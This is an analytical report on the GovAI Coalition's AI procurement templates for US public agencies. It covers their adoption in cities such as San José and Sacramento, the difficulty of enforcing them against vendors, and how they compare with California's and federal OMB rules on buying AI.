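# The GovAI Coalition's influence on US public-sector AI governance, and its critics

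## What is the GovAI Coalition, and what do its templates ask for?

The GovAI Coalition is a group of mostly US public agencies that writes shared policies, vendor questionnaires and contract terms for governments buying artificial intelligence (AI). The City of San José, California, founded it in November 2023, and its membership has since grown from dozens of agencies to hundreds. It is separate from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation also called GovAI.

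The coalition publishes templates, model documents that an agency may copy, change or ignore. It has no power to regulate anyone, but it hopes that companies will start answering questions once enough agencies ask the same ones. Critics object that the standards are voluntary, that agencies do not enforce them and that vendors are too close to the people writing them.

### Why cities struggle to question AI vendors

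Governments get most of their AI tools from outside vendors through public procurement, the formal process for buying goods and services, as Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) note in their study of purchasing in US cities. Building a system takes data, computing power and specialist staff, which few local governments have to spare. A city that wants a chatbot or a translation tool usually publishes a request for proposals (RFP) and compares the bids. If only one supplier can meet its needs, the city negotiates with that supplier directly.

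AI vendors know far more about their products than the agencies buying them do. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that was shopping for AI translation software. When the agency was comparing bids on performance, one vendor told it that the system's accuracy figure was proprietary.

A city on its own can do little about a refusal like that. It can turn the vendor down, but one city's contract rarely matters much to a large technology company, and the next bidder may be no more forthcoming. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) adds that a handful of big firms dominate the AI market, which weakens a city's threat to buy elsewhere.

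In 2023, San José's staff asked companies about privacy and data use, and the companies hesitated to answer, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's short account of its origins. The city's AI and privacy team talked to colleagues in other governments, who had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November.

By late January 2024 the coalition had 140 agencies, according to slides by Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024), *Government AI Coalition*. It admitted only government agencies in this first phase. Its goals were to agree on a single vendor form and to assemble everything an agency needs to set up its own AI rules. Volunteers drafted the documents in working groups, on top of their normal jobs. On 13 March 2024 the coalition published an open letter and its first set of templates.

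### The templates, in order of use

*A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) presents the coalition's templates as a way to take an agency's AI governance "from 0 to 90". The coalition has since revised the individual documents, but it was still presenting the same main set to California's counties in December 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

Agency staff start by adapting the coalition's AI policy template, which they take to their highest governing body, such as a city council, for approval. The adopted policy covers every AI system the agency deploys and everyone who uses one on its behalf, including contractors. It names prohibited uses, assigns responsibilities and sets out how the agency will retire a system. It also requires vendors to complete the coalition's questionnaire and accept its contract terms. The coalition leaves a good deal to each agency, though. On prohibited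 uses, its 2024 quick-start guide, *How to start governing & using AI*, advises agencies to "add or remove as your agency sees fit".

The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), the current version of its manual, sets out seven steps for carrying out the policy. A department files a purchase request. The chief AI officer, or whoever fills that role, rates the risk. The department then completes an impact assessment form on what it wants the system for and what could go wrong, while the vendor completes the questionnaire. If the risk is high or the public is likely to care, the agency consults residents. The officer approves or rejects the purchase. The agency then publishes the paperwork and trains its staff, and the department may have to report on performance each year.

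The risk rating depends mainly on whether the people a system affects can opt out and how badly it could hurt them. Some purchases, including predictive policing and facial recognition, always get a full review. When the rating is unclear, the officer should pick the higher one.

The use-case template differs in placing no demands on vendors. Staff who have already run an AI project use it to describe how they won support for the project, what resources it took and what to avoid. Other agencies download the completed template and copy what they like.

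Then comes the AI FactSheet, which the coalition compares to a nutrition label. The vendor fills it in during procurement, and the chief AI officer reads it. It has about two dozen open-ended questions. In the copy on San José's website, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the vendor gives its name and the system's and then works through 16 headed fields. These are the most demanding of them:

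- Training data: how the vendor trained the system and on what data, and whether it obtained all of that data legally and holds licences for its use.
- Update procedure: how often the models change, and whether a customer can stay on the old one.
- Performance metrics: which measures the vendor uses, how the system currently scores on them, and how a user can monitor performance after installation.
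- Bias: "What biases does the tool exhibit and how does it handle that bias?" The wording assumes that there is some, which makes a flat "none" an awkward answer.
- Poor conditions: where the system performs badly, what kinds of errors it makes and what makes them more likely.

Other fields cover test data, the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and how it explains its predictions. Six more questions deal with impact. The vendor must explain, for instance, whether a human can overrule the system and how an agency can report a problem. It must also disclose whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy, bias or disparate impact (worse results for some groups), and whether the agency may read the study.

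The FactSheet has no passing score. If a vendor answers the bias question in one vague sentence, it is up to the officer to send it back. The handbook is somewhat stricter for competitive bids. Bidders must attach a completed FactSheet, and an expert asks them follow-up questions and can score the answers from zero to five. After approval, the agency is supposed to post the FactSheet in a public inventory of its AI systems.

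San José's original complaint was about privacy and data use, but the FactSheet covers these topics in little detail. In its data-protection field, vendors list the frameworks they comply with and the certifications they hold. Questions about where the system stores an agency's prompts and whether the vendor trains future models on them are in the handbook's bidding protocol, so an agency that uses only the FactSheet would miss them.

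The vendor agreement, the coalition's model contract terms, is meant to make the statements in a FactSheet binding. The agency's legal, procurement and technology staff adapt it, and the procurement officer attaches it first to the RFP and then to the purchase contract. Once both sides sign, the vendor has ten obligations to the agency. They include requirements on performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing, and Polsky and Doty mention a duty to explain how the system generates its outputs. The agreement also does not cover privacy, for which the coalition points agencies to a separate addendum.

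The agreement also requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it accurate. Under the handbook, the vendor should send a new version whenever an update materially changes the answers. Companies that join the coalition's vendor registry also pledge, on its intake form, to "complete and maintain" a FactSheet for the systems they intend to sell to governments. But a city can rely on that pledge much less than on a clause in its own contract.

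The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a buyer's guide that lists the coalition's agreement as one of several models, warns that unrealistic demands about transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A vendor's lawyers may well strike out the clauses a small city most wanted.

The last template is an incident response plan for problems such as a system leaking confidential information or repeatedly producing wrong results. The agency's cybersecurity, privacy and AI staff fill it in and can add it to their existing emergency plans. The coalition based it partly on a federal guide to computer security incidents and partly on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal framework from 2023 for identifying and managing AI risks.

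### An example: a waste-contamination detector

San José's public inventory includes a system from Zabble that identifies contaminants in waste. According to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control*, the entry comes with a fact sheet on the system's training data and how often Zabble updates its models. Suppose a second city wants a similar system that examines photographs of recycling bins and flags the ones with rubbish in them.

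Households cannot easily opt out of waste collection, so the risk rating would depend on the second factor, harm, and therefore on what the city did with the flags. The harm would be slight if the city only used them to decide which neighbourhoods need a leaflet. Issuing fines automatically would point to a higher rating, because the GovAI Coalition lists "ticketing and fines" among the signs of a high-risk system.

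The FactSheet asks about performance but lets the vendor choose the metric. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bins are contaminated, and the detector catches 50 of them but also flags 20 clean bins. It is right about 930 bins, so the vendor can truthfully report 93% accuracy. But a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%, and 20 of the 70 households flagged did nothing wrong. This is why the GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* suggests asking vendors whether false positives (clean bins flagged) or false negatives (contaminated bins missed) are more common. A city that wants both error rates has to ask for them, because the FactSheet doesn't require them.

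The other fields would give the city more information. If the model was trained on another city's bins, it may have learned that city's recycling rules. It might perform poorly in darkness, in rain or when bags are opaque. The city would also want to know whether a worker can overrule a flag, and whether the system learns from the correction.

If the vendor answers all of this well but an update after the purchase doubles the number of false flags, the FactSheet alone gives the city nothing to enforce. A contract can add enforceable terms, as in the two-year, $460,000 software purchase that Everett, Washington, approved in July 2026. Everett's AI clauses cover much of the same ground as the coalition's template, but they do not name the coalition, so they don't prove that the city used the template. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the supplier to give the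 city the means to monitor false positive and false negative rates, let a human override any output, and open its records to audit at no extra cost. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* allow the city to order the supplier to stop using an AI feature at once. The supplier then has 30 days to fix the problem and must show that it has done so. Failure to comply is a material breach, and the supplier must cover the city against claims from third parties.

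Terms like those would let the city in the example switch off the detector while the vendor repaired it. The coalition's FactSheet clause would also require the vendor to give the city a corrected form.

### The theory of pooled buying power

In the coalition's first year, its supporters offered an explanation for why a vendor would agree to such terms.

Polsky and Doty argue that technology companies do not want to build one product for Los Angeles and another for San Francisco, and that state and local agencies are a large share of their customers. If those agencies all ask for the same things, meeting the common standard everywhere becomes cheaper for a company than negotiating with each buyer. Companies also benefit because they can fill in one FactSheet and reuse it. Sharma and Adler compare the arrangement to a union's collective bargaining. They point out that state and local governments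 spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, compared with $586 billion for the federal government.

That comparison overstates the coalition's market power. The $1.3 trillion covers everything those governments buy, including things like road building that give them no leverage over AI vendors. Sharma and Adler's own figure for worldwide "smart city" AI revenue in 2023, $693.3 million, gives a better sense of the scale, though it covers a narrower category than all government AI. The money also belongs to thousands of separate buyers, and the coalition cannot withhold any of it.

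Polsky and Doty also overstate the case. They write that a vendor contracting with any coalition member "will be required" to meet the standard clauses. This is better read as a hope, since membership does not commit an agency to use the agreement. Doty worked for San José and helped to run the coalition. Sharma and Adler are more careful. They report that members struggled to get vendors to complete the FactSheet when each asked alone, and did better once they shared completed forms through the registry. They also call it an untested assumption that agencies' pooled demand can match the power of large vendors, who may balk if the standards cost too much to meet.

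Cooperative purchasing is a more direct way to achieve the same goal. It lets one agency buy on a contract that another has already negotiated, so a single well-drafted agreement can serve many cities, including those with no lawyer available. The coalition made cooperative purchasing a goal in March 2024. *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* (Andrews, 2025) reports that the coalition opened an AI Contract Hub in February 2025 with Pavilion, a contract-search platform. Agencies can search the hub for contracts to reuse.

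Governments that reuse contract language spread weak terms as easily as strong ones. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, found that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in one dataset came through a single cooperative programme, and it warns that everyone often ends up with the first contract's wording. Its researchers also sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. They classed 77% as standard boilerplate and 5.3% as transparency provisions, such as audit rights and reporting duties.

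## Who uses and enforces the templates, and how do other cities' rules compare?

Membership is a poor measure of the GovAI Coalition's influence. An agency can join without adopting the coalition's AI policy, adopt the policy without using the vendor agreement in any contract, or sign a contract with good AI terms without ever enforcing them. Membership is still tempting to use as a measure because the coalition regularly publishes those figures but very little about adoption, contracts or enforcement.

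### Joining and adopting

The GovAI Coalition counted just over 150 agencies when it published its first templates in March 2024. Government Technology, the trade publication that hosts the coalition's annual summit, reported about 550 at a later summit. The coalition's slides from August 2025 listed over 850, and Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported more than 900 in April 2026. From August 2025 to April 2026, individual membership rose by about a fifth, from 2,500 to 3,000, while the number of agencies rose by only about 6%. Much of the recent growth seems to have come from more people joining at agencies the coalition already counted.

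Some of those agencies may never have signed anything. In its FAQ, the GovAI Coalition says that an agency registers by signing a letter, but a government employee can also join alone by filling in a form. If one employee's form is enough to add an agency to the total, the figure of 900 is mostly a count of agencies where members work, whether or not those agencies signed. The City of San José puts its public list of members at "over 600 agencies." The lower number may reflect the difference between agencies that signed and employees who joined alone, or the page may be out of date.

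Signing the letter doesn't commit an agency to much either. The agency gets a vote on the coalition's leadership, a place on the public list and the right to sit on committees. According to the GovAI Coalition, it also "retains complete authority to adopt or not adopt" anything the coalition produces. Under a drafting note in the margin, agencies can even replace the word "join" with something they find easier, such as "align". Members mainly get access to one another. In April 2026, Maddy Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-society group, praised the coalition to San José Spotlight as a network through which governments, civil society and industry share knowledge.

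Adoption is harder to measure. The August 2025 slides include template-based AI policies among members' achievements but don't give a number. The coalition asks each agency to upload its adopted policy to a shared repository, so it could presumably produce a count. The procurement figures are small relative to the membership. According to one slide, members have submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, or roughly one for every eight agencies. Another slide puts the number in the AI Contract Hub at more than 50. Contracts in the hub don't have to include the coalition's vendor agreement, so neither figure shows how many vendors have accepted its terms.

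The membership letter commits agencies to credit the coalition, in a footnote for instance, whenever they build on its work, but counting only the cities that do so would miss Sacramento. The City of Sacramento's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which took effect on 9 January, never mentions the coalition, yet its opening is nearly identical to that of the GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025). Both promise "comprehensive, yet flexible" governance of AI systems "used by, or on behalf of" the government, and both start their list of objectives with guidance that is clear and easy to follow. San José's own policy opens in different words, so Sacramento's staff probably worked from the template or from another city's copy of it.

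### What adoption changes

The membership letter is good evidence for the criticism that the coalition's standards are voluntary. But any model document is voluntary until a government adopts it, and then that government's staff have to comply.

San José's rules give the reply some support. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) covers employees, contractors and volunteers who buy, build or use AI for the city. It prohibits real-time and covert biometric identification, emotion analysis, social scoring and the manipulation of people's behaviour. It also prohibits fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. Every AI system must undergo a risk review. Staff who learn that a system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours, and the city must stop using a system that no longer benefits it unless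 the chief information officer grants an exception. Employees who break the rules risk discipline up to dismissal, and a violation by a contractor running AI on the city's behalf can be a breach of contract.

All of that is mandatory for San José's employees. But the city is a weak test of the coalition's influence, because it founded the coalition and might well have written something similar without it. In Government Technology's *AI Group, New Guidelines to Chart a Path Forward for San Jose*, the city's CIO, Khaled Tawfik, describes the policy as developed through the coalition. Tawfik signed it for the city and also chairs the coalition's board. A stronger test would be a city that had no part in the drafting but took on obligations it would otherwise have avoided.

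San José's policy also relies on the city to check itself. The digital privacy officer coordinates the risk reviews, and the CIO, who directs the city's technology projects, decides on exceptions. The policy doesn't require an outside audit or a public record of violations. The FactSheet is partly discretionary, since the purchasing department has to obtain technical documentation from a vendor only when the privacy officer asks for it. The coalition advises agencies to take their policy to their highest governing body, but the CIO and the city manager signed San José's.

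San José may have tightened these rules since. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent* reported in April 2026 that city officials had approved an updated framework for managing AI and data, but its description of the framework comes from a LinkedIn post by Tawfik. The council voted that week to turn the coalition into a nonprofit, but the agenda item, reproduced in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), covers only the nonprofit and a $150,000 grant to set it up. A copy of the city's AI policy from the same month still had the June 2024 text, so that text remains the better guide to what San José requires.

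Sacramento comes closer to the stronger test, and its policy is also binding. Departments must consult the city's AI officer before trying to buy an AI system, the city must review the system's risks, and employees who violate the policy can lose their jobs. But Sacramento's list of prohibited uses includes none of San José's five bans. It covers uses such as job candidates answering interview questions with AI and staff putting work data into public chatbots. Elsewhere, the policy tells staff not to substitute AI-generated content for human judgement, which partly overlaps with San José's ban on fully automated decisions. The policy requires technical documentation but doesn't mention the FactSheet, and it has no procedure for retiring a system. So even a reliable count of cities using the template would show little about how strict their rules are.

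Unlike San José's policy, Sacramento's also commits the city to try to notify unions before introducing AI that is likely to have more than a trivial effect on working conditions, and to meet with them on request. This gives a party outside management a reason to watch what the city does. San José's largest public-sector union sought firmer protection in March 2026, when it proposed contract terms that would bar the city from using AI to replace workers, according to StateScoop.

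### Purchases that never reach a contract

A city that wants to bind its vendors as well as its staff must put the terms in a contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often cities do this. It is based on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Three of the cities had already changed their purchasing practices for AI. Employees described adding FactSheet questions to their RFPs and wording from the vendor agreement to their contracts. Most of the cities preferred to "selectively adopt" the parts of the coalition's documents they cared about most rather than use the documents whole.

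That is real evidence of early use, since the coalition published its first templates only about three months before the interviews ended. The evidence is limited because the researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and ended up with mostly large cities, which have more staff for this work than a typical local government. They also kept the cities anonymous, so a reader can't look up the contracts and see which clauses remained after negotiation.

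Much of the AI that cities use never goes through the process the templates were written for. Cities commonly let employees make small purchases at their own discretion, often on a government purchasing card. One procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the cost thresholds for such purchases exist to sort them by risk. But price is a bad guide to the risk of AI, because some of the most widely used tools are free, and one interviewee's city had run a generative AI pilot for $5.

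When an employee signs up for a free transcription service, there is no RFP, so nobody asks the vendor for a FactSheet. The employee also accepts the vendor's terms of use without negotiation, and the technology department may never hear about it. An IT leader in the study recalled a similar case, in which a free transcription tool put residents' information at risk of disclosure. The vendor could also have used the data to improve its models.

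Cooperative purchasing can cause the same problem. A city that buys through another government's contract often doesn't renegotiate it, so if the original has no AI terms, the city misses its chance to ask for them.

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review separate from procurement. Such a review can catch free tools that the purchasing department would never see. One city also sent donated technology through its central procurement process. San José reviews technology procurements that involve AI, and its *Generative AI Guidelines* also cover staff who use services such as ChatGPT directly. The guidelines restrict what staff may put in a prompt unless the city issued the tool. Rules like these can keep residents' details out of a chatbot, but they can't make the company behind it accept an audit or report its error rates.

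Some cities may also face legal limits on how they question vendors. In 2024 a participant from Portland, Oregon, told the GovAI Coalition that the city's procurement team thought state laws on transparency and fairness to vendors could make it illegal to vet AI vendors. The coalition replied that it had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done", and that the answer depended on what an agency asks and how it gets the information. It invited Portland to work through the problem in its committees.

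That reply is reasonable but doesn't settle much. An agency that asks every bidder the same questions in a public RFP looks fairly safe from complaints of favouritism, but one that screens vendors informally before it opens the bidding is more exposed. Procurement law differs from state to state, so the coalition can't resolve this with a single national template, and an agency's own lawyers have to decide.

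### Holding vendors to the terms

Cities also need a way to make vendors comply, and most of the employees' accounts of this were discouraging. Johnson and colleagues heard about vendors that refused to change their contract terms, withheld data they had collected on residents or staff, or would not let a city opt out of having its data used for training. Some added AI features to software already under contract, after the city had lost its best chance to bargain. Several employees struggled to switch off AI features in office software that their colleagues relied on every day.

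Cities did sometimes cancel or reject products over AI concerns. One stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. In another, a vendor told Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Rebecca turned the purchase down because the AI review was mandatory and that answer was unacceptable under city policy.

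Rebecca's case is the best argument in the study for adopting a binding policy. Rebecca's city had no more market power than its neighbours, and the vendor never gave in, but Rebecca had the authority to say no. In other cities, the people running AI reviews could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even when the vendor fell short of the city's standards. Johnson and colleagues recommend giving reviewers explicit power to reject a system because of the harm it could do. A city can do that without waiting for other agencies to make the same demand.

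A city can refuse a product before signing, but to enforce a performance clause afterwards, it has to know that the system is performing badly. Vendors often provided no evaluations after installation. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still working well, but the vendor gave it neither results nor advice on how to get them, so staff devised their own measures. Other employees thought monitoring was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to look for results that would put it in breach.

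Even when cities get performance figures, they may not know how to judge them. A privacy specialist in the study wanted to know what level of accuracy or error a city should accept. Reform efforts like the coalition's deliberately leave that decision to each city so it can set its own risk tolerance. This makes sense for a group whose members range from transit agencies to states, but a small city can adopt every template and still have no threshold to write into its contract.

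Johnson and colleagues conclude that vendors' resistance casts doubt on whether buyers alone can discipline this market, and they raise direct regulation as an alternative. The study shows how much resistance the coalition faced, but it ended too soon after the first templates came out to show whether the coalition has since changed vendors' behaviour.

### Disclosure required by law

San Francisco's rules instead apply when an employee uses AI, regardless of how the city acquired it. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) require staff to document any use of AI for public-facing or sensitive work through the "22J process", named after the chapter of the city's code that requires a public inventory of AI. This requirement would cover a free chatbot that never went through procurement if an employee used it for that kind of work.

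San Francisco's guidelines also require staff to tell the people affected when AI has contributed substantially to a piece of work. The notice must name the tool and its version, confirm that an employee reviewed the result, and give a contact for questions or corrections. San José's policy includes a general commitment to disclose the city's use of AI but doesn't prescribe such a notice.

San Francisco relies heavily on employees to check the output of the AI tools they use. Under the city's guidelines, staff should use generative AI only where they know the subject well enough to review its output, and should watch for bias and correct it by hand. An employee who misses an error may also fail to recognise that the work was sensitive enough to document.

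New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 also required agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they had used. The coalition's handbook calls for a public inventory too, but an agency that adopts the handbook can delete that page, while a San Francisco department would need the city to change its code to drop the requirement.

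## Has the coalition influenced California's rules or federal guidance?

There is no good evidence that the GovAI Coalition has influenced California's rules or federal guidance. California's executive orders, guidelines and vendor form don't mention it. Its closest link to federal guidance seems to be a letter in which university researchers urged the White House's budget office to look at the coalition's templates. There is much better evidence that federal guidance influenced San José.

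Evidence of the coalition's influence could include a citation, distinctive shared wording, a part in the drafting, or a change that followed its advice. Similar content isn't enough, because almost anyone writing questions for an AI vendor in 2024 would have asked about bias and training data. Timing can also mislead. Eight days after the coalition published its first templates in March 2024, the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) began requiring state departments to ask every bidder about generative AI, but the governor had ordered rules on the subject in September 2023, before the coalition existed.

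A missing citation doesn't settle whether the coalition had influence either. Sacramento's policy shares the coalition's wording without citing it, so the wording of the state and federal documents is worth comparing with the coalition's as well.

### California's rules for its own departments

On 6 September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images and other content. The State of California's *Executive order* gave state agencies until January 2024 to issue guidelines on buying and using GenAI, and until January 2025 to update the state's contract terms. The agencies were to build on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Officials also had to consult state workers or their organisations, along with industry experts and academics.

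The State of California (2024) published the guidelines in March. They list four state departments as authors and cite the two federal documents and the state's own material. The order's call to engage "relevant stakeholders" could have included the coalition, but nothing in the guidelines suggests that it took part.

In some respects the guidelines are stricter than the coalition's templates for cities. Departments must issue a written solicitation for every GenAI purchase, whatever the price. The department's chief information officer (CIO) must evaluate the risk and consult the state technology department, even for purchases through an existing state contract. If a vendor adds GenAI to a product without the department's consent, the department must consult again. These rules address small purchases, reused contracts and unexpected new features, all gaps that Johnson and colleagues found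 in cities.

The guidelines distinguish between "intentional" purchases, where a department sets out to buy GenAI, and "incidental" ones, where GenAI is part of something else. Both need a risk evaluation. The guidelines don't treat computer vision or machine learning as GenAI on their own, so they probably wouldn't cover a camera system that flags contaminated recycling bins, although the coalition's policy template would.

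Cities aren't bound by any of this. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* describes governors' orders as directives to state agencies. The 2023 order mentions localities only to say that it doesn't allow them to spend state funds on GenAI. Local governments can still opt in to some of the state's terms by ordering GenAI office tools through state-negotiated contracts, under the department's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process*.

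### The state's vendor form and the AI FactSheet

The March 2024 guidelines also required bidders to complete a "GenAI Disclosure & Fact Sheet", whose name resembles that of the coalition's AI FactSheet. The state's July revision, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), has six numbered items, compared with 23 questions in the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*.

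Five of the six overlap with the coalition's questions. The state asks for the model's name and version, the product's owner, a description, the use cases and the "intended information domain", while the coalition asks for the system, the vendor, an overview, its purpose and its "intended domain". The state also asks for the name and owner of every model in the product and the number of parameters (a rough measure of size), whereas the coalition accepts a general description of the model. A buyer could learn from the state's form, for example, that a small company's chatbot runs on a much larger company's model.

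The sixth item has no direct equivalent. Vendors must explain how the system "is not adversely affecting" decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Unlike the coalition's bias question, California's item is worded as if there were no harm, so vendors can more easily answer it with a reassuring paragraph.

The state's form omits most of the other questions, including those about training data, test data, updates, inputs and outputs, performance, robustness, the conditions in which the system does badly, and whether a human can overrule the output. These omissions matter in practice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh (2024) describe a city with a sizable Vietnamese population that bought a translation tool after the vendor assured it that the system had been trained and tested on Vietnamese, but the tool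 couldn't handle the dialect that residents used. The FactSheet's question about test data, which California's form lacks, would at least have given the city a chance to find this out.

California's form, however, has a signature line and a penalty, which the FactSheet lacks. Vendors that sign agree to report any new use of GenAI, and those that withhold information risk disqualification or a void contract. According to Industry Insider, officials told vendors that the state wouldn't use the form to disqualify them. They presumably meant that disclosing GenAI use wouldn't count against a bidder, since the form allows disqualification for omissions.

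Neither form credits the other. The coalition says in a footnote that IBM Research's AI FactSheets 360 project "heavily inspired" its questions, and it took its worked example from IBM too. A heading like "intended domain" could therefore have come to both forms from IBM, as could any closer match in the state's earlier version. The order of events does little to show whether one form influenced the other. Slides from 7 December 2023 on the City of San José's website show the coalition still trying to agree on a first version of the FactSheet, with a vote planned for late January, the same month state officials were due to finish their guidelines.

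The state then dropped its form. Under the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), bidders must instead notify the state in writing if they will supply GenAI, or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract's performance. The department's CIO then assesses the risk, and the state can add special contract terms or reject the bid.

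Most of the detailed questions now go to the state's own staff. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) is a 28-page form with a second part for moderate and high risks. The completed form is confidential, whereas the coalition tells agencies to publish their paperwork. Departments also can't change the standard terms without the state's approval, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*. California seems to have been moving away from the coalition's public, adaptable templates.

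Unlike the coalition, vendors have a documented opportunity to shape the state's terms. Industry Insider reported that officials invited them to a forum on the draft contract language and accepted written comments. This doesn't show which clauses changed as a result.

### The 2026 executive orders

On 30 March 2026 Newsom signed a second order on procurement. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

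Newsom's executive order asked only for recommendations on certifications that "may be incorporated" into contracting, so Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) overstates its effect in describing it as "establishing new requirements" for companies. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) more accurately calls the order "legally modest". Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order concerns companies seeking to sell to state agencies and doesn't tell those agencies to reopen existing contracts. There is no sign that the state has officially published the recommendations.

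The order doesn't mention the coalition, and it directs departments to share good practice through the state's own technology council and AI community. Still, a certification that requires vendors to explain their safeguards would be closer to the FactSheet than the current notice. If the state publishes one, it will be worth comparing its questions with the coalition's.

Newsom's later order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (18 September 2026), deals mainly with the safety of the most advanced models. It sets deadlines for an independent verification scheme and does not change the procurement rules.

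### What federal agencies have to do

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI rules for federal agencies through memoranda, which don't bind states or cities. In March 2024 it issued M-24-10, a memorandum on using AI, and published a *Request for Information* (2024) to get advice on buying AI.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, including Johnson and Silva, who led the city procurement study, replied on 26 April. They called the coalition's work "commendable" and encouraged OMB to review its templates "to inform federal considerations". This is the best lead on federal influence, but it is a recommendation from outsiders, and the coalition doesn't appear to have sent its own comment. The recommendation would count as influence only if OMB had changed something in response.

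Some of the researchers' advice came from OMB. The researchers wanted vendors to let agencies switch off AI features added after a purchase, and cited a passage about opting out in OMB's memo M-24-10. If a later federal contract term resembled one that cities wanted, the idea could easily have come from the federal government.

OMB issued its purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, later in 2024. The Trump administration replaced both documents on 3 April 2025, with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains the new rules without mentioning the coalition, though a summary could easily omit a footnote that cites it.

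M-25-21 focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, benefits or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and provide for human oversight and appeals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must make the waiver public.

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies award or renew from 1 October 2025. According to Wiley, it emphasises testing systems before award and securing continued rights to test and monitor them. Vendors may not train publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent, and they may keep government information only when the contract reasonably requires it. This position on data is firmer than the one in the coalition's FactSheet. M-25-22 also recommends terms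 that prevent vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too difficult or expensive.

The federal rules are weaker on disclosure. Agencies decide whether a solicitation should require vendors to disclose their use of AI. The definition of an AI system also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, even though city staff had some of their worst trouble with this kind of software.

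OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. It requires agencies to include contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality when they buy large language models. Those requirements came from an executive order President Trump signed in July.

The table compares the three sets of purchasing terms.

| | Coalition's vendor agreement | California's GenAI guidelines, with 2025 changes | M-25-22 |
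|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The agency and vendor that sign it | State departments, and vendors through bids and contracts | Federal agencies, and vendors through contracts |
| Trigger | An agency puts it in a contract | A GenAI purchase at any price, or material use of GenAI by a contractor | An AI contract awarded or renewed from 1 October 2025, outside national security systems |
| Vendor disclosure | An accurate, current FactSheet | Written notice of GenAI; a six-item form until 2025 | No general duty; agencies decide when to ask |
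| Testing | Performance, bias and audit terms, with thresholds left to the agency | The department tests before deployment and keeps evaluating | Testing before award, then continuing rights to test and monitor |
| Remedy | Whatever the signed contract allows | Disqualification for hiding GenAI, rejection of risky bids, or other legal relief | Ordinary contract remedies |

### Federal guidance and San José

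The best-documented influence is the federal government's on San José, the city that founded the coalition. In 2023 San José assessed its AI governance against the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff graded the city on 72 subcomponents, from 1 (no action yet) to 4 (established and constantly improving). The averages were 2.3 for governing AI, 2.3 for managing risks, 2.8 for mapping them and 1.7 for measuring them. The measuring score was low partly because many of its items concern building models, and San José mostly buys its AI.

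The review found that the city needed a formal AI policy, and staff listed drafting one as the next step. San José had such a policy by 2024. This documented change followed a federal framework's advice, whereas there is no comparable evidence of the coalition's effect on California's state government or the federal government. The framework may not be solely responsible for the change, since staff used it as a supplementary "sanity check" and the improvements were already part of a city strategy.

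San José tried to influence NIST in return. In a review of NIST's framework, city staff complained that it was repetitive and tedious to work through, and suggested a shorter list for people who have to use it daily. NIST hosts the review in its online AI resource centre, but the review is San José's own work and doesn't mention the coalition.

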